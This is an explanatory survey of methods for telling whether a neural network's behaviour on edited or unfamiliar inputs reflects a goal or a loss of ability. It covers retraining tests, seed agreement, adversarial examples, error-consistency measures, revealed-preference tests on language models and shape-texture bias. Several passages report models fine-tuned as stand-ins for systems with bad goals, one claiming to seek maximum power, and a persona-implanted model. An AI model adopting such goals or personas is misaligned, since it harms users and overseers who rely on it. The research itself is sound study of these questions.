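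The extra training also changed which words seemed to matter. One common score measures how far a model's confidence falls when researchers remove the words an explanation marks as important. For explanations found by random search, this score was up to 24.16 points lower in models trained on edited texts. Hase and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme on unfamiliar inputs, which makes explanations look better than they are. They don't claim that their training removes all influence of the seed.

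### Retraining, and whether it tests the same model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which goes further and trains new networks only on edited images. The researchers rank each image's pixels by estimated importance, replace the top share with the average color, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on altered test images. They repeat the training five times for each condition and compare the result with removing pixels at random.

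The random removals show why retraining matters. A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on images with the same damage scored 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and the original network lost about 63 of its 76 points because it hadn't been trained on such images.

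Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one under study, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

This second possibility is a serious problem for anyone studying preferences. If they remove a proxy and retrain, the new network can learn the intended feature and score just as well, even if the original network relied entirely on the proxy.

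Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data shows how the original and retrained models can differ. Each example has 16 features. All 16 contain a shared source of noise, but only four contain the signal that determines the label. When the other 12 are removed first, the original linear model's performance drops quickly, while a retrained model's performance doesn't drop until all 12 are gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the original probably did depend on them. Retraining correctly shows that these features carry no signal about the label, but it doesn't show whether the original model used them.

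Retraining remains in use despite these problems. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as computationally demanding but among the more defensible tests, because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar inputs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that retraining scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) lists variants that keep more of the original model by fine-tuning the existing network or only its final classifying part.

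Sometimes researchers can avoid the unnatural input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs with square patches blacked out. Its predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, it classified a partly hidden flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of its predictions were unrelated to what was still visible.

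A different kind of classifier, the vision transformer, processes an image as separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out without painting over them. This network usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm. The comparison suggests that the black squares both hid the worm and added a pattern that looks rather like a crossword.

### What agreement between seeds can show

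Researchers can test whether the seed decides an output by training several copies of a system that differ only in their seeds, checking that all of them do well on ordinary inputs, and then giving them the same edited inputs. Running one model repeatedly only measures how much that model's own answers vary.

When the copies disagree, their shared training did not determine the answer. Their abilities may have broken down, or they may have learned different goals. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, for example, some copies might learn to seek doors and others red things, and each would pursue its target competently. Researchers can check for this by giving each copy many edited inputs. A copy that goes to the red object every time has a stable tendency, even if the other copies do not share it.

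Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because copies with the same architecture tend to make the same mistakes. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks of various sizes on the x² task, and the outputs of 14 grew in roughly straight lines on both sides of the training range. They also trained a group of ReLU networks on a function that falls off with the square of the distance from a center, and tested them at distances outside the training range. The networks' disagreement was only 9% as large as their error, a pattern Rocha and colleagues call "consensus without competence".

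Copies can also agree because they all fall back on the same default. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight image and text datasets that outputs often drift toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, it is roughly how often each class occurs in training. Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so fixed terms in the network dominate the output.

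Such a default can resemble a preference for caution. In one of their setups, a network predicts the reward for each answer, which is 1 if right and −4 if wrong, and it can also abstain for a reward of 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for a blind guess is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on its default will abstain. All the copies might then abstain on a strange image even though none of them detected that it was strange. Researchers can check for this by calculating the best constant answer from the training labels and seeing whether the copies have converged on it.

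The edit can add a cue that every copy has learned to recognize, as the black squares may have done. Copies may also agree because they share a starting point. The ten BERT models in Hase and colleagues' experiment all began from the same general training, so their agreement could reflect that training rather than the task. Repeating the test with other architectures and, where possible, other starting models makes agreement more informative.

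### Adversarial examples

Kang and colleagues found that predictions on adversarial inputs do not drift toward a default. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a network that confidently calls a clear picture of a dog a cat may be following a pattern that really predicts the label, even though the network seems to have broken down.

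Their definitions use two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not push a network to use ears and tails rather than a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

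To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so that a standard classifier mistook it for a target class. They then labeled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. Yet when the target classes were random, classifiers trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

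In a harder version, the original class determined the target, so all the dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then be wrong about ordinary dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which indicates that the tiny alterations contained real information about the classes. According to the theory, an alteration designed for one network often fools others because they have learned the same non-robust features.

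If this is right, some errors that look erratic pass the seed test because the network is competently using a non-robust feature as a proxy. People may also be able to detect some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed the labels that machines had given to adversarial images, and did so well above chance for most of the images.

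Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples do not come from predictive patterns. His method changes an image so that one classifier mistakes it for the target class while ten others, trained from different seeds, still recognize it. With the usual attack method, 52.1% of the examples also fooled a freshly trained network. With his, 98.6% fooled the classifier they were made for, but only 0.8% fooled a new one. Networks trained on his examples did not learn the original classes, scoring 2.5% on ordinary images. The same classifier can therefore make two errors that look identical to a person, one from a predictive pattern and the other from a quirk of its weights.

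Ilyas and his co-authors accepted this result. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their view, since new networks learned nothing useful from the examples that did not transfer to other networks.

Other replies questioned what the retrained networks had learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that when the target classes were random, faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the harder version rules this out, because there the robust features point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels and found that it also generalized to the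 original test set. Engstrom and colleagues think the same process explains this result. If a mediocre classifier labels green pictures as frogs, a network trained on those labels will learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

The harder version also allows a rough test of which cue a network favors, since visible shapes predict one label and non-robust features another. Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks followed the non-robust features more. When Nakkiran repeated the test with the usual attack, the result depended on how he limited the size of the alteration. Under one limit, 23.7% of answers matched the non-robust features and 40.4% matched the visible shapes. Under another, 33.2% matched the non-robust features and 27.3% matched the visible shapes. A network's apparent preference can thus depend on how strongly the edit expresses each cue.

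It can also depend on the training method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. They call these features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". Classifiers trained on labels may therefore agree partly because they were trained that way, and not only because of the images.

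Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured agreement between seeds. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from other seeds and compared the group's average output on the original and altered images. They divided this difference by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration shifts the group's output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 suggests a bug in the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each color value could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8 steps.

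Crawford and colleagues also applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and color shifts used in training to the adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of the examples built not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the original label. This check needs only one network, unlike the comparison between seeds. Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum, and they warn that their measure may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

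### When nobody can train a second copy

Training several copies of a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers who edit prompts need another comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes in the first test may not reflect gender bias.

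Yang and colleagues argue that any edit to a text changes both the fact of interest and the wording that expresses it. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect of the patient's gender or the style of the text.

The direction of the changes matters too, because two edits can change the same number of answers even if one scatters them and the other pushes them all the same way. In a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction, so their method does not explain away every effect.

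How strange an edit is also depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of a small language model, Gemma-2b, on film reviews. They counted an edited review as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. When they masked the words that one importance method had picked out, 94.8% of reviews were out of distribution for the version trained to follow instructions, but none were for the version fine-tuned on the task. When other language models filled the gaps with fluent words, the share for the instruction-following version fell to between 1.4% and 8.3%. Hase and colleagues' results with replacement words suggest that fluent text can still change more than the researcher intended.

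*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids artificial edits by comparing each question with similar real questions from the same dataset. But these questions often differ from the original in several features at once, which makes it harder to tell which feature changed the model's answer.

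## Whether errors are consistent or scattered

Researchers who have only one trained model can give it the same input many times and check whether it repeats the same mistake. An agent that pursues an unintended goal should go wrong in the same way each time, because it keeps heading for the same thing, while an agent whose abilities have failed should go wrong in many different ways. Both expectations have important exceptions, but researchers have based several measurements on them.

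### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues borrow a standard split of error from statistics. For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option. Let f be the model's answer in one run, written the same way, and f̄ the average of f over many runs. The average squared error then divides exactly into two parts:

average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f̄ − f|²

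The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how far individual answers fall from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. The classical split averages over retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and vary only the random sampling of its answers and the worked examples in the prompt.

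Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times and is right 3 times. If all 27 errors fall on one option, its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), with the correct option first. The squared bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 and the variance is 0.18, so error-incoherence is 0.18 / 1.80, or 10%. If the errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, the average answer is (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The squared bias falls to 1.08 and the variance rises to 0.72, so error-incoherence rises to 40%, although accuracy is still 10%.

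A model that picks among the four options at random has an error-incoherence of 50%, not 100%. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. If a model is wrong in a fraction e of its runs, its error-incoherence is 1 − e if all its errors are the same wrong option and 1 − 2e/3 if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| Runs with a wrong answer | All errors on one option | Errors spread over three |
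|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 of 30 | 90% | 93% |

The measure therefore separates the two patterns fairly well in a model that usually fails, but hardly at all in one that usually succeeds.

For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use a version based on logarithms, which would give about 11% and 73% for the 30 answers above. They report that the different versions give qualitatively similar results.

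### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. They also included safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question.

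Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held in every setting. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared different runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

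In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. They take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps. However, the smaller networks stagnated once they could no longer follow the right path, which lowered their variance, so a failure of ability made their errors more consistent.

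Bias is defined only relative to a correct answer, so the method is hard to apply to open-ended behavior. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks specified the intended objective well, and they worry that bias would dominate in capable models trained on a poorly specified one.

### Objections to the measure

Soon after publication, RobertM (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. RobertM also argued that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity, or disposition to act in a certain way. One of the researchers agreed with the point about the broken model. Another conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The paper's current text uses "error-incoherence", while the abstract on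 the ICLR conference site still has "incoherence".

The finding on length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Scattered errors can also have several causes within a model. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* lists losing track of information given early on, failing to look for information, and weighing values badly. It proposes repeating the key information just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. The post has no results yet, but the test would take few resources to run.

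*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism. They applied the logarithmic version to invented answers to a three-option question. A model that was right in 8 of 9 runs scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 runs scored 0.125. The logarithmic average is concentrated almost entirely on the most common answer, so when that answer is correct, nearly all the remaining error counts as variance. A model's score can therefore rise as it becomes more accurate, even if it changes its answers less often.

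To see whether this mattered in practice, Graham and colleagues tested three families of open models on the hardest fifth of MMLU. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for two of the families, but four other measures, including how often two runs disagree, fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models scatter more on hard questions. The problem is less likely to affect the comparison of long and short runs on the same question, because accuracy was similar in both groups.

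### Models that contradict themselves

Graham and colleagues argue that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent between the options. In an earlier experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and researchers interpreted the frequencies of their choices as preferences. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

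To reduce both problems, they wrote 175 short questions that have a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into incompatible positions, meaning ones that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as the entropy H = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in position k. The effective number of positions is e^H.

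Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. The researchers compared them with versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow sets of examples. Other researchers use such models as stand-ins for systems with bad goals. The version trained to write insecure code had an average H of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked about unintended goals, it claimed in one run to seek maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place.

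A model known as Wolf was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier work reported that it adopts a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that it is equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asks "Who am I?", which suggests a loose association with the topic more than a stable identity. Researchers who only count how often such a model gives misaligned answers cannot tell whether it has a lasting goal or switches between personas.

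Loss of ability may explain some of this scatter. The insecure-code model and one trained on examples of cheating scored 16 and 20 percentage points below GPT-4.1 on a school mathematics test, and they were also the most scattered. But Wolf's score on that test did not drop. In models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency.

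Graham and colleagues also asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, for example with a user who hopes the answer is yes, a user who hopes it is no, and a user who expresses neither hope. They separated variation in the answers between framings from variation within a single framing. When a model's answers scattered noticeably, they varied several times more within a framing than between framings. If the model were simply matching its answers to users' hopes, the answers would be consistent within each framing and change between framings.

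A model can also give steady answers that are inconsistent with each other, and repeating one question would not reveal this. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compares models' direct probability estimates with estimates rebuilt from the same models' judgments about the parts of each question. DeepSeek's answers had the second-lowest noise of any model tested, but 44% of the variance in the mismatches between its direct and rebuilt estimates persisted across repeated runs, the largest share of any model.

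### Choices that some goal could explain

Economists check whether choices made in different situations are consistent. Suppose a buyer has 10 coins. When apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, the buyer takes 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, the buyer takes 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the buyer spent all 10 coins but could have bought the other basket for 8 and spent the rest on more food. If the buyer always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both choices.

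The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. Let x_t be the basket chosen at prices p_t. It is directly revealed preferred to x_s if x_s was affordable at the time, that is, if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t. Suppose that one such comparison, or a chain of them, ranks x_t at least as high as x_s. The axiom then requires that x_t cost at least as much as x_s at the prices where the buyer chose x_s:

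p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s

Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that, by Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximize some continuous utility function in which more is better. A utility function gives each basket a number, higher for preferred baskets. By assuming that the buyer makes no mistakes and that the goal stays the same when prices change, the theorem avoids the problem that any behavior fits any goal. Even with these assumptions, many different utility functions can fit the same choices.

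Researchers usually report the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, they count a comparison only if the rejected basket cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e that leaves no contradictions. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1, and the buyer above scores 0.8.

### How random choosers pass

A perfect score means little if the test is easy to pass. A buyer who faces only one budget cannot fail. Suppose the buyer with 10 coins picks a basket at random from each of the two budget lines, with every point equally likely. A contradiction occurs only if each basket falls in the third of its line that the other budget also covers. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a random buyer passes about 89% of the time.

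Budgets that differ mainly in size are even less informative. If prices stay fixed and the buyer has more money on one occasion, they could not have afforded the larger basket on the other, so the two choices cannot contradict each other. Echenique, Lee and Shum note that the test can have low power when spending varies much more than prices.

The usual remedy is to calculate how often random choosers would pass. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this benchmark to work by Gary Becker in 1962 and Stephen Bronars in 1987. The pass rate can differ greatly between tests. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices would pass one of the simpler tests about 43% of the time, but one of the full tests only about once in ten million attempts.

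### Language models as buyers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets to divide between two goods. The goods were risky assets, payments now or later, payments to itself or another person, and meat or tomatoes. They ran the set 100 times in each of these four domains, and 81 to 95 runs per domain satisfied GARP completely. The test was demanding, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed it. The model's average index was at least 0.997 in every domain, higher than the average for people given the same tasks.

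The researchers then changed only how they stated the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were identical, so the model would have made the same choices if it had a stable preference and could act on it. But the average index fell to 0.698 for payments to itself or another person, and to about 0.9 in the other domains. Offering 11 options instead of a free division lowered the index to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell, but by less. The simplest explanation is that the model could apply its apparent preferences only in a familiar format. Chen and colleagues suggest unfamiliar wording as one possible cause.

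Later studies have adopted the comparison with random choosers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), all four models tested were significantly more consistent than simulated random buyers. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models 161 rounds of trade-offs between moral positions and compared each with random choices from the same options. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, compared with about two expected by chance. Another 30 did not beat 90% of the random choosers. Those 30 results are hard to interpret because each round offered only 100 randomly drawn options, which may not have included the one that a model with stable preferences would like best.

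*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model and its version, and the subject. It recommends treating them as diagnostics rather than as evidence of a stable utility function.

Strict tests like GARP treat every contradiction as a violation, but researchers can also fit a goal while allowing for some randomness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical decisions. They asked four model setups how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Then they estimated how costly each model seemed to consider a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. In their formula, the model usually picks the option with the lowest expected cost, but sometimes picks another:

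probability of an action ∝ exp(−expected cost of the action)

The fitted costs predicted between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions, while the models' self-reported costs predicted only 24% to 60%. But in some domains a model deferred almost every time, which the formula can fit by giving deferral a cost near zero. When the researchers added each model's earlier probability estimate to its prompt, the models became more decisive, and the fitted costs predicted 85% to 100% of decisions.

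Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' effective preferences. It could also mean that the models had not been using their own estimates properly and were deferring by default. The fitted costs describe the behavior equally well under either interpretation.

### Stuck agents and deliberate randomness

Consistent errors can come from a breakdown. The sphere agent whose view was upside down stayed near the top of the map, and a classifier that gives one wrong answer in every run has an error-incoherence of zero. GARP can be just as misleading. An agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies the axiom perfectly, because its choices maximize the product of the two quantities. A fixed habit can therefore pass a test that almost every random chooser fails. (GPT-3.5 did not follow this particular habit in the original tasks. Its fitted preferences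 imply that it moved spending toward the cheaper good.)

Shuffling the answer options can show whether a model is choosing by letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) requires that the value a model assigns to an option not depend on its label. If the model with 27 identical errors keeps choosing B after the researchers reorder the answers, it is following the letter. If it keeps choosing the same text under a new letter, it is responding to the content, perhaps because it has a false belief about the subject. False beliefs probably cause most consistent errors on a science test, so squared bias on such a test is weak evidence of an unintended goal.

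Scattered behavior can come from a real goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player facing a strong opponent plays each move a third of the time, because any pattern would help the opponent. A commenter on RobertM's post made this point about game players in general, and added that varied output is often what a writer wants from a language model. Researchers could tell a skilled player from one that moves at random because it is broken by changing the scoring. If a win with rock counted double, the skilled player would adjust how often it played each move, but the broken one would not.

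Scatter can also disappear when researchers measure outcomes instead of actions. An agent with two equally short routes to the cheese may take either, so its moves vary even though it always arrives at the same square. Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem on SWE-bench by comparing which tests the repaired software passes rather than the steps the model took.

How strongly consistent errors suggest a goal therefore depends on how often breakdowns produce them too. Suppose a goal and a breakdown are equally likely explanations at first, and a goal would produce consistent errors 90% of the time. If breakdowns did so 50% of the time, consistent errors would raise the probability of a goal to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If breakdowns did so 80% of the time, it would rise only to 53%. The 80% rate may be more realistic for very unnatural inputs, since networks often fall back on a constant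 answer when given them.

Scattered errors would be stronger evidence in this example. They would lower the probability of a goal to 17% in the first case and 33% in the second, provided researchers had ruled out ambiguity, indifference and deliberate randomness. Even then, they would count only against a goal guiding behavior on that input, not against one the agent pursues in familiar conditions.

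## Image classifiers shown conflicting cues

When an image classifier can't interpret an edited picture, it may give an answer that matches none of the picture's cues. The usual score for cue-conflict images leaves out such answers, which is one reason researchers still disagree about whether standard networks favor texture over shape or often just fail to recognize shapes in pictures this strange.

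### Combining one object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet photographs. CNNs scan an image with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. The researchers then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

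The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but these look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the low scores might have shown only that the networks could not handle such images. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which keeps an image's statistics closer to those of a photograph. They also replaced any source picture that one of the four networks misclassified. This meant each network could recognize the cat and the elephant skin separately, though it does not show that the network could still recognize the cat under the elephant skin.

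Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on the category they thought it showed. For people and networks alike, the score was:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

### Answers that match neither cue

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, use two hypothetical networks to show that this ratio hides how often a network names neither the shape nor the texture. One names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while the other names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, even though the first gives an unrelated answer to 90% of the images and the second never does.

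A network guessing at random among the 16 categories would name the shape in one image out of 16 and the texture equally often. Its shape bias would be 50%, so a classifier that had failed completely would appear to give the two cues equal weight. Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched either cue next to the shape-bias ratios, and noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

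The size of that fraction depends on which answers the scoring allows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test considers only those that belong to its own categories. Suppose a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog. Rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, so the test would count the answer as cat. Kim and colleagues scored CNNs both ways and report these averages, from which the last column follows:

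| Scoring | Shape | Texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels allowed | 4% | 21% | 75% |
| Labels restricted | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The restricted averages should be treated with some caution. They imply a shape bias of 40%, but 13 of the 14 restricted scores that Kim and colleagues list for individual CNNs are below 30%.

When all labels were allowed, three quarters of the answers matched neither cue, as we would expect if the networks often broke down on these images. In the other quarter, the networks named the texture about five times as often as the shape. Random guesses would match the two about equally often, so breakdown alone does not explain these answers.

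Some of the unrelated answers may also come from one of the cues. Given the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 ranked indri (a kind of lemur) second and black swan third, as it did for the elephant skin alone. If it had answered "indri", the ratio would have left that answer out, although the texture was probably responsible for it. Researchers could check for this by comparing a network's unrelated answers with its answers to the texture picture alone and the object picture alone. Answers that resemble neither set would be better evidence of a breakdown.

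### Testing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues also asked people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed with each other more on shape (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73) than on texture (0.29), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

The low figures for texture may partly reflect how people see. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. A network may also easily classify a texture that people cannot name.

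To avoid mixing the cues, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that each contain one cue. For ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, they traced the object's contours in white on a black background. For ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. When all labels were allowed, CNNs correctly classified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

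The researchers then scored each cue separately. If r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels, then:

sensitivity = average of 1/r over all images with that cue

Sensitivity scores a correct label as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 0.01 in hundredth, so a near miss gets partial credit. ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. By this measure it recognizes the two cues about equally well, even though its shape bias on cue-conflict images is 22%.

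BagNet-9 provides a check on the measure because it can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to take in a whole outline. As expected, its sensitivity was 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture.

Kim and colleagues also tested quantized networks, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. As precision fell from 32 bits to 2, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs and less sensitive to both cues, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. Their abilities were breaking down, but anyone who looked only at the shape-bias ratio would have concluded that they were coming to favor shape.

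Networks trained to resist adversarial examples showed a similar pattern. One of the most heavily trained had a shape bias of 74%, far above the standard ResNet-50's 22%, but its sensitivity to shape was only 0.43. A network may get worse at recognizing each cue and still go by shape more often when the cues compete, so a higher shape bias does not mean that it recognizes shapes better.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its white outlines on black resemble the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues distrusted, and the networks failed to name more than half of them. Kim and colleagues reply that unfamiliarity matters less here because the networks do much better on these images than on cue-conflict images. The two sensitivities also come from different categories, so comparing them involves comparing different objects, such as hourglasses and strawberries. When the researchers used less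 distinctive categories, the preference score based on the two sensitivities no longer detected the effects of training methods meant to promote shape. And because no image contains both cues, the sensitivities measure what a network can recognize but can't show which cue it favors when the two conflict.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network may also follow one cue in a conflict but depend on another in ordinary photographs, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suggest that a network may follow the texture in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, not because the network needs it. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

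They removed texture by smoothing away fine detail with a filter that keeps edges sharp, and color by converting the photographs to grayscale. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, their term for the shapes of the object's parts. Twenty people took the same test and could click "not clear" if they did not recognize the object. The table gives accuracy on the edited photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

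| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs depend mainly on local shape. The networks depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

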